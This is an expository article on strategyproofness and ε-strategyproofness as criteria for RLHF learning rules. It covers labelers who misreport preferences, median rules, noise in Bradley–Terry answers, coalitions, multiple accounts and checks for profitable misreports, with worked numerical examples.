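# Strategyproofness and ε-strategyproofness as criteria for learning from human feedback

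## Preference training as a mechanism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People say which of two outputs they prefer, an algorithm fits a numerical reward to their answers, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well on that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) says RLHF has become the predominant method for aligning large language models.

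People disagree about what a good output is, and one trained system has to serve all of them. A participant who understands this may misstate their preferences to steer the system toward what they want. Strategyproofness is the condition that no participant can gain by doing this, whatever the other participants say. Under the looser condition of ε-strategyproofness, a participant may gain, but never by more than a small amount ε. Both conditions come from mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who act in their own interest.

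### From comparisons to a policy

A *labeler* is a person whose answers go into training. A group that answers with one voice, such as a company department, also counts as one labeler. Each labeler receives a fixed list of comparisons, and the answers make up that labeler's *preference dataset*. To get from answers to a reward, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward that a labeler attaches to output $y$ for input $x$, the probability that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

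$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, the labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73.1% chance of preferring the better output, and a difference of 2 gives 88.1%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to every reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, and even unlimited comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the rewards. The model also treats how often a labeler prefers an output as a measure of how strongly they prefer it, so a labeler who picks the same output every time appears to care more than one who picks it three times in four.

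Fitting the reward means searching for the function $r$ under which the recorded answers are most probable. The next stage trains the *policy*, which is the system's rule for choosing outputs, possibly at random, given an input. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the same system before preference training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

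Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Rawat explains that without the penalty, training tends to drift towards degenerate outputs on which the fitted reward is wrongly high. The best policy under this objective is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy produces the higher-reward one 73.1% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 88.1% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes this formula for the best policy into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate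 reward model.

All this is straightforward for one labeler, but with several, developers usually pool the answers and fit a single reward. Rawat points out that this reward depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, so it isn't a neutral measure of "human preference". DPO has the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting implicitly aggregates labelers by the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place on each ballot. A preference-training pipeline is therefore already a voting rule, even if its developers don't think of it as one, and voters can manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

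For example, suppose one of two labelers prefers output A to output B by a reward difference of 1, and the other prefers B to A by the same margin. If both answer truthfully, the first chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second 26.9%, so the pooled rate is 50% and the fitted rewards are equal. If the first labeler instead chooses A every time, the pooled rate rises to 63.4% and the fitted difference becomes 0.55 in A's favour. At $\lambda = 0.5$, with a reference model that produces A and B equally often, the policy then produces A 75% of the time instead of half the time. The first labeler does prefer A, and misrepresented only the strength of that preference.

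*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that labelers whose answers are probabilistic can steer the learned policy by altering their choice probabilities, which convey the strength of their preferences. It also finds that RLHF converges to a strategyproof issue-by-issue voting rule in the limit where answers are deterministic and a labeler can misstate the direction of a preference but not its strength. Real answers lie between these cases, which is one reason to want a condition that allows for degrees of strategyproofness.

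### The vocabulary of mechanism design

Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, describes a social choice as the aggregation of participants' preferences into a single joint decision. Mechanism design studies the case where those preferences are private and the participants act strategically. The standard formalism, as presented in Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), has four parts. Each participant $i$ has a *type* $t_i$, their private information about what they want, and sends a *report* $\hat t_i$. An *outcome function* $g$ maps all the reports to one outcome. Each participant's *utility* $u_i$ depends on the outcome and, in the simplest case, on their own type alone.

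Preference training closely matches this framework. The type is the labeler's true reward function, the report is the preference dataset, the outcome is the policy, and the labeler's utility is the policy's expected reward under that true reward function. The outcome function is the whole training algorithm, which maps datasets to policies and is called the *learning rule* for short. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) sets up RLHF in this way and defines strategyproofness for learning rules accordingly.

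A strategy is a plan for what to report given one's type. In a *Nash equilibrium* each participant's strategy is best given the strategies that the others actually use, so nobody gains by changing alone. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is the version for people who do not know one another's types: each strategy is best on average, under a probability distribution over types that everyone shares. A *dominant strategy* is best against anything the others might report, sensible or not. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC), or strategyproof, if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone:

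$$u_i\big(g(t_i, \hat t_{-i});\, t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(\hat t_i, \hat t_{-i});\, t_i\big) \quad \text{for all } i,\ t_i,\ \hat t_i,\ \hat t_{-i},$$

where $\hat t_{-i}$ stands for the reports of everyone except $i$. The left side is the utility from the truth and the right side the utility from some other report. For the approximate version one subtracts ε from the right:

$$u_i\big(g(t_i, \hat t_{-i});\, t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(\hat t_i, \hat t_{-i});\, t_i\big) - \varepsilon.$$

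Researchers who train auction rules as neural networks use a quantity called *regret*, which An and Du define as the most that one participant could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed. A mechanism is ε-strategyproof when regret is at most ε for every participant and every combination of types and reports, which is a stronger condition than low average regret over sampled cases.

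### A vote over a number

Three colleagues share an assistant and must agree on how cautious its answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ruth wants 2, Omar wants 4 and Jan wants 6. Each person's utility is the negative of the distance between the chosen number and the number they want.

If the rule takes the mean of the reports, truthful reports give a setting of 4, and Jan's utility is −2. If Jan reports 10 instead, the mean moves to 5.33 and Jan's utility rises to −0.67, a gain of 1.33, so the DSIC inequality fails. Ruth now has a reason to report 0, which pulls the mean back to 4.67. The setting is then only 0.67 above where truthful reports would have put it, but Jan's and Ruth's reports no longer show what they want.

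The median, or middle report, is also 4 when everyone is truthful. If Jan reports 10, the median is still Omar's 4. If Jan reports 3, the median drops to 3, which is worse for Jan. In general, no one can gain by misreporting. Let the other two reports be $a$ and $b$, with $a \le b$. The median is a person's own report if that lies between $a$ and $b$, and otherwise it is whichever of $a$ and $b$ is nearer to that report. So one person can produce any setting from $a$ to $b$ but none outside that range, and reporting truthfully produces the setting in the range closest to the one they want. This holds for every $a$ and $b$, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

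The mean still satisfies the inequality with "minus ε", provided ε is large enough. ε has to cover the worst case, which is larger than Jan's gain of 1.33. With three people, the worst case is someone who wants 3.33 while the other two report 0. An honest report gives a mean of 1.11, and a report of 10 gives the 3.33 they want, for a gain of 2.22. The smallest ε for which the mean is ε-strategyproof is therefore 2.22. For $k$ people on the same scale, the worst-case gain is $10(k-1)/k^2$, or about 0.1 when $k$ is 100.

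The median's guarantee does not require utility to be a distance. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied *single-peaked* preferences, where each person has one best point on the line and outcomes get worse the further they lie from it, though not necessarily at the same rate on both sides. He showed that if people report only their peaks, every strategyproof, efficient and anonymous rule (one indifferent to who cast which ballot) is a median of the reports plus some fixed ballots, fewer in number than the voters. A designer can use the fixed ballots to set a default. For example, adding two at 3 to the three colleagues' reports keeps the setting at 3 unless all three people want to move it in the same direction. Adding two at 0 instead makes the rule choose the lowest report. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes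 that choosing the report at any fixed position in the sorted list is strategyproof.

Strategyproofness here depends on single-peaked preferences. Suppose that Jan likes 6 best but prefers 2 to 4, perhaps because Jan finds a half-cautious assistant the most annoying. Reporting 6 truthfully gives 4 and reporting 0 gives 2, so Jan is better off lying. With single-peaked preferences, even a voter who knows every other ballot cannot gain by lying. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much a voter must know to manipulate safely when preferences are not single-peaked. If voters can rank three or more options in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves almost no strategyproof rules. Moulin warned that single-peakedness does not extend directly to two dimensions, and the rewards in preference training have many more than two.

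### Why dominance

The weaker equilibrium conditions are easier to satisfy, so a designer needs a reason to insist on strategyproofness. The main reason comes from Nisan, who objects that strategic voting is not transparent, depends closely on how others vote, and becomes complex when many voters do it. If a rule is only Bayesian incentive compatible, a labeler has to trust that the others will be truthful and that the assumed distribution of their preferences is right. Labelers who work through a contractor and have never met have little basis for either belief, but under a dominant-strategy rule they need no beliefs about each other.

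Strategyproofness also benefits the developer, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood assumes sincere answers. If labelers answer strategically, fitting the model recovers the reward they pretended to have. Similarly, in a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so bidders bid less than the item is worth to them, and a seller who wants to know those values has to infer them from a model of how bidders reason. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so truthful bidding is dominant and the seller can read the values directly from the bids.

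Dominance in this inequality means that telling the truth is at least as good as any alternative, but not necessarily better. Under the median rule, for example, Jan gets 4 by reporting either 6 or 10. Treating reports as sincere therefore assumes that people will tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. That seems reasonable for most labelers, but it does not follow from the inequality.

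### Who misreports, and who merely answers badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that people who label outputs for a language model might systematically misreport their preferences to amplify particular biases and promote narratives they favour. For example, a rater with strong political views might do this when comparing two answers about immigration. If departments share a model, and legal wants hedged drafts while sales wants blunt ones, each has a reason to exaggerate its preference, and one department of four has far more influence on the result than one rater among thousands. Users whose ratings feed later training are in the same position as raters, but with less supervision. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models crowd workers who misreport to gain long-term influence over the aggregate or a larger payment, on a platform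 that reweights workers over time.

More data does not correct this kind of error. Rawat describes a similar result for online pricing, where buyers misreport information about themselves to get a lower price. A seller who takes the reports at face value loses revenue in proportion to the number of customers, because buyers are responding to the pricing rule and will keep misreporting as long as it is in place.

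Careless answers are a separate problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded answers are not preferences, because people answer without holding an opinion or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because the inconsistency was directionally biased, averaging over more raters would not remove it. Strategyproofness does not help either, because it removes the incentive to misreport a preference, and these raters have no settled preference to misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the validity of the answers must be addressed before how to combine them, which seems right for data of this kind.

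Malicious data poisoning differs from strategic feedback in its aim and in the defences that suit it. Work on adversarial corruption, as Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise it, assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the samples and may flip the preferences in them, and seeks training methods that are robust to this corruption. A strategic labeler wants a particular policy and lies only when lying brings that policy closer, so a developer can change the labeler's behaviour by changing the learning rule. An attacker need not want any particular policy, and these incentives don't work on someone who simply wants the system to fail. Even if a strategyproof rule did persuade a saboteur to be honest, the saboteur would report a real preference for a bad system, and the rule would count it like any other.

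## Writing the condition for a learning algorithm

To apply the general inequality for strategyproofness to preference training, a designer first has to decide which misreports to allow for and what labelers want from the trained policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues make these choices in two definitions, one exact and one with slack ε. Other researchers studying learning from strategic data choose differently, and the same algorithm can satisfy the condition under one set of choices but not under another.

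### The reward parameter and the dataset

In these definitions a labeler's type is a *reward parameter* θ, a vector of $d$ weights. A known function φ describes each output $y$ to an input $x$ by $d$ numbers, its features, and the labeler's reward is the weighted sum

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

Suppose the features are caution and brevity, and a labeler's true parameter is $\theta^* = (2,1)$. An output with features (0.9, 0.2) then has a reward of 2, and one with features (0.3, 0.4) has a reward of 1.

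A designer could instead allow any reward function as a type. A labeler's view of one input might then be unrelated to their view of any other, so a few hundred answers would reveal little about their views of the remaining inputs. With weights, each answer carries information about every output that shares the same features. But a labeler whose reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features has no $\theta^*$, so a truthful report is undefined for them. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards to future work.

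The report is a dataset of answers to $n$ comparisons that the developer chose in advance. A truthful labeler answers each one at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that $\theta^*$ implies. In the example, this labeler picks the first output 73.1% of the time. A strategic labeler chooses another parameter $\tilde\theta$ and answers with the probabilities it implies. Exaggerating both weights with $\tilde\theta = (6,3)$ raises the rate to 95.3%, while overstating brevity alone with $\tilde\theta = (2,4)$ lowers it to 59.9%.

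Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the length of the true parameter but not that of $\tilde\theta$, so a labeler can exaggerate until the answers are practically certain. That seems right, since no developer can stop a person from always picking the same output. But the labeler can't report $\tilde\theta$ directly, because the learning rule receives only the sampled answers.

### What the labeler wants

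If $\rho$ is the distribution of inputs that the system will meet, then the labeler's utility from a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\theta_i^*}(x,y)\big].$$

For tasks with several steps, the labeler adds up the rewards from each step. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results both for tasks with one step and for tasks with several.

A labeler's utility could depend on the fitted reward instead of the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their approach with work by Hao and Duan, whose labelers try to influence the estimated reward, and they argue that people care about what the system does rather than an intermediate estimate. The choice affects which rules are strategyproof. Suppose a rule averages the reward gaps between outputs A and B that two labelers report, and the policy always produces the output that the average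 favours. The true gaps in favour of A are 1 for the first labeler and 0.4 for the second, so truthful reports average 0.7. If the first labeler reports 1.6 instead, the average rises to 1, which matches that labeler's true gap. This misreport helps a labeler who cares about the fitted reward but not one who cares about the policy, which produces A either way.

Now suppose the second labeler prefers B by 0.8. The average is 0.1, so the policy produces A. If the second labeler instead reports preferring B by 1.2, the average falls to −0.1, the policy switches to B, and the labeler gains 0.8. This misreport moves the fitted reward by only 0.2, so a check on how far reports can move the fitted reward would flag the harmless misreport as the larger one.

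$J_i$ also leaves out the penalty for departing from the reference model. If the training objective has the usual penalty, this omission is enough to make a lone labeler exaggerate. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, $\lambda$ is 1, and the labeler prefers A by 1. Even if the developer learns the reported gap perfectly, the trained model produces A 73.1% of the time after a truthful report and 95.3% of the time after a reported gap of 3. The labeler gains 0.22 by offsetting part of the penalty's effect. If the labeler's utility included the same penalty, labeler and developer would be maximizing the same quantity, and truthful reporting would be optimal. Whether $J_i$ should include the penalty depends on why the developer uses it. A labeler who dislikes degenerate outputs shares some of the developer's reasons, but one who simply wants more of A does not.

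### The definition and its quantifiers

Let $\hat\pi$ be the learning rule, $D_i^*$ a dataset that labeler $i$ samples from $\theta_i^*$, $\tilde D_i$ a dataset sampled from $\tilde\theta_i$, and $D_{-i}$ the datasets of all the other labelers. The rule is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_i^*\sim\theta_i^*}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_i\sim\tilde\theta_i}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

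for every labeler $i$, every $D_{-i}$ and every $\tilde\theta_i \neq \theta_i^*$. It is ε-strategyproof if the same inequality holds with ε subtracted from the right side. Both sides use the labeler's true reward, because $J_i$ contains $\theta_i^*$ whatever the labeler reports.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do not explicitly quantify over $\theta_i^*$. The developer doesn't know its value, so a useful guarantee has to hold for every value it might take, which adds a fourth "for every" to the condition.

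The expectation averages over the randomness in the labeler's own answers. A labeler who samples from $\theta^*$ may draw an unlucky set of answers, but the definition depends only on the strategy's average result. This assumes that labelers care about average utility and would not accept less of it for a more certain result.

The definition fixes the other labelers' datasets, which can contain any answers, including ones that no sensible reward parameter would make likely. A weaker condition would fix the others' parameters and average over their answers too. Any rule that satisfies the definition satisfies this weaker condition, because an inequality that holds for each dataset also holds on average, but the reverse is false. Suppose 11 labelers each answer one comparison between A and B, and the policy follows the majority. One of them prefers A by 1. If the other ten split evenly, this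 labeler decides the outcome and gains 0.27 by always answering A instead of doing so 73.1% of the time. If each of the ten is equally likely to pick either output, they split evenly only 24.6% of the time, and the average gain is 0.066. With a hundred other labelers, the average gain is 0.021.

The definition gives a gain of 0.27 for any number of labelers, because an even split is always among the possible datasets. The definition may seem too strict for a large anonymous crowd, where nobody knows when their answer will be decisive. It suits a company whose departments talk to each other, or a platform where late participants can see earlier ratings.

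### How answer noise breaks the exact condition

Suppose there is only one labeler, who values output $a$ at 1 and output $b$ at 0. The labeler compares $a$ with $b$ an odd number $n$ of times, and the policy produces whichever output won most of the comparisons. Ordinary reward fitting without a penalty has the same result, since the fitted reward is higher for the output that the labeler picked more often.

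If the labeler samples truthfully, each answer is $a$ with probability 0.731. The policy then produces $a$ with probability 0.731 after one answer, 0.822 after three, and 0.952 after eleven. A labeler who exaggerates, answering as if the gap were 20, gets $a$ almost every time, because exaggerating removes nearly all the randomness from their answers. The gains from exaggeration are about 0.27, 0.18 and 0.05 respectively, so majority rule is not strategyproof even for a single labeler whose interests the developer fully shares.

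These figures are for a reward gap of 1, but ε has to cover every gap. Let the gap be $\Delta$. The gain is $\Delta$ times the probability that the majority goes the wrong way. For small gaps, the probability of answering $a$ is about $1/2 + \Delta/4$, and the share of $a$ answers has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The average share therefore lies $\Delta\sqrt n/2$ standard deviations above one half. With $u = \Delta\sqrt n/2$ and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution,

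$$\text{gain} \;\approx\; \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{2}\right) \;=\; \frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,u\,\Phi(-u).$$

The product $u\,\Phi(-u)$ reaches its maximum of about 0.17 near $u = 0.75$. The worst gain is therefore about $0.34/\sqrt n$, and it belongs to a labeler whose gap is about $1.5/\sqrt n$. Exact calculation gives slightly lower values:

| Answers $n$ | Gain at a gap of 1 | Worst gain over all gaps | Gap with the worst gain | $0.34/\sqrt n$ |
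|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.278 | 1.28 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.183 | 0.83 | 0.196 |
| 11 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.44 | 0.103 |

At $n = 101$, a labeler with a gap of 1 gains less than one millionth, but the worst gain is about 0.034. A developer who tested only labelers with strong preferences would badly underestimate ε. Halving the worst gain takes four times as many answers.

The problem extends beyond majority rule. For any rule applied to this comparison, let $h(p)$ be the expected share of $a$ in the policy's outputs when each answer is $a$ with probability $p$. Every labeler who prefers $a$, weakly or strongly, wants $h$ to be as large as possible. A labeler with a small gap truthfully answers at $p = 0.55$ and one with a large gap at $p = 0.9$. If truth is best for both, then $h(0.55) \ge h(0.9)$ and $h(0.9) \ge h(0.55)$, so the two are equal. The same holds for any two values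 above one half, so $h$ is constant there. Because $h$ sums the probabilities of finitely many answer patterns, it is a polynomial in $p$, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. With finitely many noisy answers to one repeated comparison, an exactly strategyproof rule therefore produces $a$ equally often on average whether the labeler loves $a$ or hates it, which makes the rule useless to the labeler.

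Kleine Buening and colleagues meet the same obstacle with many labelers. Their learning rule, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's parameter, takes the median weight on each feature, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case within the estimation error. They assume that the available policies can set the average of each feature independently within some range, so the best policy for known weights depends only on their signs. Truth-telling is then exactly dominant for a labeler if the rule has direct access to that labeler's parameter, even if it has to estimate everyone else's. If it has to estimate that labeler's parameter too, errors can flip the sign of a weight, and the exact guarantee fails. They instead prove a bound on the gain from misreporting that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as in the example, and differs from labeler to labeler. The bound holds with probability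 at least $1-\delta$, a qualification absent from the definition of ε-strategyproofness.

### Choosing a distribution or choosing the answers

A real labeler can look at each comparison and choose whichever answer serves them best, rather than picking a parameter and sampling answers from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered defining misreports at the level of individual answers, for instance by letting labelers flip answers after sampling them, but decided against it because it would mix strategic manipulation with "post hoc noise correction".

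The single-labeler example supports them up to a point. Suppose the definition required that, for every set of answers a truthful labeler might draw, no other set would have been better. When the truthful draw happened to contain a majority for $b$, the labeler would gain 1 by flipping answers. Such draws become rarer as $n$ grows but are always possible, so ε would be 1 for every $n$, and more data would not improve the guarantee. Averaging over draws avoids this problem.

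Limiting the labeler to misreports that some $\tilde\theta$ could generate does not keep noise correction out of the definition. When the labeler exaggerates, the gain of 0.27 comes entirely from noise correction, yet the definition counts it as a gain from misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues' reason therefore justifies averaging the truthful side over its noise, but not limiting the misreports.

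A designer can make the condition stricter by averaging over truthful answers while letting a misreporting labeler choose every answer. If no fixed list of answers beats truthful sampling, then no random mixture of lists does, and sampling from $\tilde\theta$ is one such mixture. For majority rule the two versions give the same ε, because a labeler who exaggerates enough can get as close as they like to answering $a$ every time.

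A rule can be strategyproof when labelers can only choose the parameter their answers are sampled from, but not when they can choose each answer. Suppose a rule asks for the same comparison between $a$ and $b$ twice. If the labeler answers $a$ and then $b$, the policy produces $a$. If the labeler answers $b$ and then $a$, it produces $b$. If the two answers agree, the policy picks $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. A labeler who samples both answers from the same parameter is equally likely to give either mixed order, so the policy produces $a$ half the time whatever the parameter is. The rule is therefore exactly strategyproof under the definition that only allows labelers to misreport the parameter. But a labeler who chooses each answer can guarantee $a$ by answering $a$ and then $b$. If that labeler values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, their expected value rises by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

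That rule is impractical, but more ordinary rules have the same gap. With two features, each comparison splits the plane of possible parameters along a line through the origin. Ten different comparisons make 20 sectors, so a labeler can make any of 20 answer lists nearly certain by exaggerating in some direction. But there are 1,024 possible lists, and a proof under the definition gives no direct protection against the other 1,004, some of which may exploit quirks of the fitting procedure. Labelers who know the algorithm well are most likely to find such a list, so a designer worried about them should ask for the stricter version.

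### Reporting a reward model and a group size

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports a whole reward model, a number for every possible output, and also its size $w_i$, the number of members who share those preferences. If the trained policy is $\pi$ and the group pays $p_i$, its utility is

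$$u_i = w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(y)] - p_i.$$

The payment is there to make truth-telling optimal, and setting it to zero gives preference training without money. Their condition for dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is

$$u_i\big((r_i,\vec r_{-i}),(w_i,\vec w_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big((r_i',\vec r_{-i}),(w_i',\vec w_{-i})\big)$$

for every group, every true reward model and size, every false pair $(r_i', w_i')$, every set of reports by the others, and every initial model. Both sides use the group's true reward model and true size to value the result. The quantifier over initial models gives a guarantee that a provider can carry over when it replaces the base model, which Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition does not mention.

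The condition here has no expectation over answers, because a group states its rewards directly. This removes the difficulty with noise in theory, but in practice a department would probably fit its reward model to comparisons by its own staff. The fitted model, including its errors, would then count as the department's true preference under the condition.

Sun and colleagues also consider noise that enters after the report, for example because the provider estimates a group's valuation from a sample of outputs. This noise again makes the exact guarantee approximate. If it never shifts a reward by more than η, a group can gain at most $2w_i\eta$ by misreporting its reward model under their payment rule. For a group of ten and an η of 0.05, the gain is at most 1, shared among members whose rewards each lie between 0 and 1.

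Reward models need a common scale, or a group could multiply all its rewards by ten and dominate the training objective. Sun and colleagues require non-negative rewards that either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1. A group can still exaggerate within these limits. For example, a group whose rewards for three outputs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can report 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total is still 1, but the reported gap between its best and worst outputs has grown from 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison-based definition has no such normalization, because labelers report choices rather than numbers.

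The provider weights each group by its reported size, so a department of 30 that claims 60 members doubles its weight even if it reports its preferences truthfully. Kleine Buening and colleagues give every labeler equal weight, so their definition doesn't cover this lie. A developer who weights departments by headcount needs the broader condition or a reliable staff list.

### Caring about one's own data

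Research on strategyproof regression predates this work on RLHF and makes a different assumption about what participants want. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, and separately Perote and Perote-Peña, studied people who supply training data for a prediction rule and want its predictions to fit their own data. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) repeats Dekel and colleagues' example of the fashion chain Zara, which predicts demand at each store partly from store managers' reports. Popular items are in short supply, and there is ample evidence that many managers manipulated the quantities they requested.

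Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, write the condition with slack. Participant $i$ has data points $(x_{i,j}, y_{i,j})$, where the $x$ values are public and the $y$ values private. The participant's *personal risk* $R_i(f, S_i)$ is the average error of the prediction rule $f$ on their true data $S_i$. Let $f$ be the rule learned when $i$ is truthful and $\bar f$ the rule learned when $i$ misreports. The learning algorithm is ε-strategyproof if

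$$R_i(\bar f, S_i) \;\ge\; R_i(f, S_i) - \varepsilon$$

for every combination of datasets and every false report by $i$. The participant wants low risk, so the inequality means that lying never reduces it by more than ε. There is no sampling noise in this condition. As Chen and colleagues point out for their own results, nothing depends on how the data arose.

Without that noise, a rule can use the data and still be exactly strategyproof. Dekel and colleagues showed that minimizing the sum of absolute errors, with a suitable way of breaking ties, is strategyproof when each participant has one data point. If the rule must predict a single number for everyone, that number is the median.

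Taking the median of all labels is not always strategyproof when participants have several points each. Suppose the rule predicts one number, the first participant's labels are 2, 2 and 10, and the second's are 9 and 9. The median of all five is 9, which gives the first participant an average error of 5. By reporting the 10 as a 2, this participant moves the median to 2 and cuts their true average error to 2.67. Dekel and colleagues' mechanism, as Balkanski and Zhu describe it, first replaces each participant's labels with copies of that participant's own median. The first participant's labels become 2, 2 and 2, which is the same change they would have made by misreporting. A developer can't do the same for a preference labeler, because the developer can never fully tell from noisy answers which way to adjust.

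Raters of a language model usually care about more than their own data. Someone who wants an assistant to promote a political view wants it to do so on other users' prompts too, and $J_i$ captures this by averaging over all inputs. A legal department, however, may care only about the answers its own staff receive. A designer can represent this by replacing ρ in $J_i$ with a separate input distribution $\rho_i$ for each labeler. If the policy can tell legal's prompts from sales' prompts and answer them differently, much of the conflict between the two departments disappears, along with the reason to misreport. Using $J_i$ with the shared ρ for such departments could lead the designer to reject a good rule.

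The regression condition can also misdescribe what people want. A store manager who expects to sell 40 coats may want 60 in stock. The condition fits this manager only if the private label is 60, the quantity the manager wants. A company that reads the truthful report as a demand forecast will then be wrong.

Small changes in a condition or a rule can invalidate a proof. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in Perote and Perote-Peña's conditions for a family of strategyproof line-fitting rules, gave counterexamples, and supplied stricter conditions that work. They also showed that quantile regression, which generalizes absolute-error fitting by penalizing errors above and below the line differently, is not always strategyproof in several dimensions, even though choosing a fixed quantile is strategyproof in one dimension.

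### Outside the condition

Both of Kleine Buening and colleagues' definitions consider changes to one labeler's report at a time, so neither covers coalitions. Suppose a rule takes a majority vote on each feature to give the policy more of it (+1) or less (−1), and three labelers' weights on caution and brevity are (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−3, −3). Truthful votes give less of both features, and the first two labelers each have a utility of −2. Neither can gain by voting differently alone, but if each also votes for more of the feature the other wants, the policy has more of both. Their utilities rise to 2, while the third labeler's falls from 6 to −6.

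*Group strategyproofness* rules out such trades. In Chen and colleagues' version, no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. Absolute-error regression with one point per participant satisfies it. Balkanski and Zhu's approximate version rules out coalitions in which every member gains at least ε and someone gains more. It still allows one member to gain a great deal while another gains nothing, so it doesn't prevent a member from lying as a favour to another.

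One person with several accounts can do what a coalition does, without persuading anyone. In the vote on how cautious an assistant should be, Ruth, Omar and Jan wanted 2, 4 and 6, and the median was 4. If Jan opens two more accounts and reports 6 from each, the median becomes 6. The median is still strategyproof for each account, but Jan has gained by controlling three of them. A developer therefore has to verify identities separately, or make the number of accounts part of the report, much as Sun and colleagues do with group size.

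The definitions also assume that the developer picks the comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that labelers can't influence how well their data cover the possible policies, because coverage depends on the inputs and outputs shown, not on the labels. This is true of contractors working through a fixed list, but not of users who rate answers to their own prompts, since they can ask about one subject 500 times or rate only the conversations that help their cause. To cover such users, the definitions would have to count the inputs they chose and the answers they left unrated as part of their report.

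The definitions also assume that a labeler knows $\theta^*$ and can answer according to it without effort, but reading two long outputs takes time. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who check an AI system's suggested answers and whose effort the employer can't see. The AI is wrong with probability $p$, and an annotator who works harder is more likely to catch the error. If pay is linear in the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to $1/p$.

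In a simple case of their model, an annotator who exerts effort $e$ catches an error with probability $e$ and bears a cost of $e^2/2$. If each correct answer earns $R$ and the AI is wrong with probability $p$, the annotator chooses $e = Rp$. To get the annotator to catch half of the errors, the reward must be 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues avoid such large rewards by planting tasks on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus for catching the error. This works because each planted task has a known correct answer. A labeler's preference doesn't have one, so a developer can plant obvious comparisons to catch people who click at random, but can't use them to check whether someone thought carefully about a close comparison.

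## Checking an existing algorithm for profitable misreports

To check whether a learning rule is strategyproof, a developer looks for a counterexample. The developer picks a true reward parameter for one labeler, fixes the other labelers' datasets, and computes that labeler's utility from answering truthfully. Next, the developer tries other reports, values each resulting policy by the labeler's true rewards, and records the largest gain.

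A single profitable misreport proves that the rule isn't strategyproof. The labeler's gain is also a lower bound on ε, so a gain of 0.25 means the rule isn't ε-strategyproof for any ε below 0.25. A search that finds no profitable misreport proves very little, because it tries only some of the cases in which a labeler could misreport.

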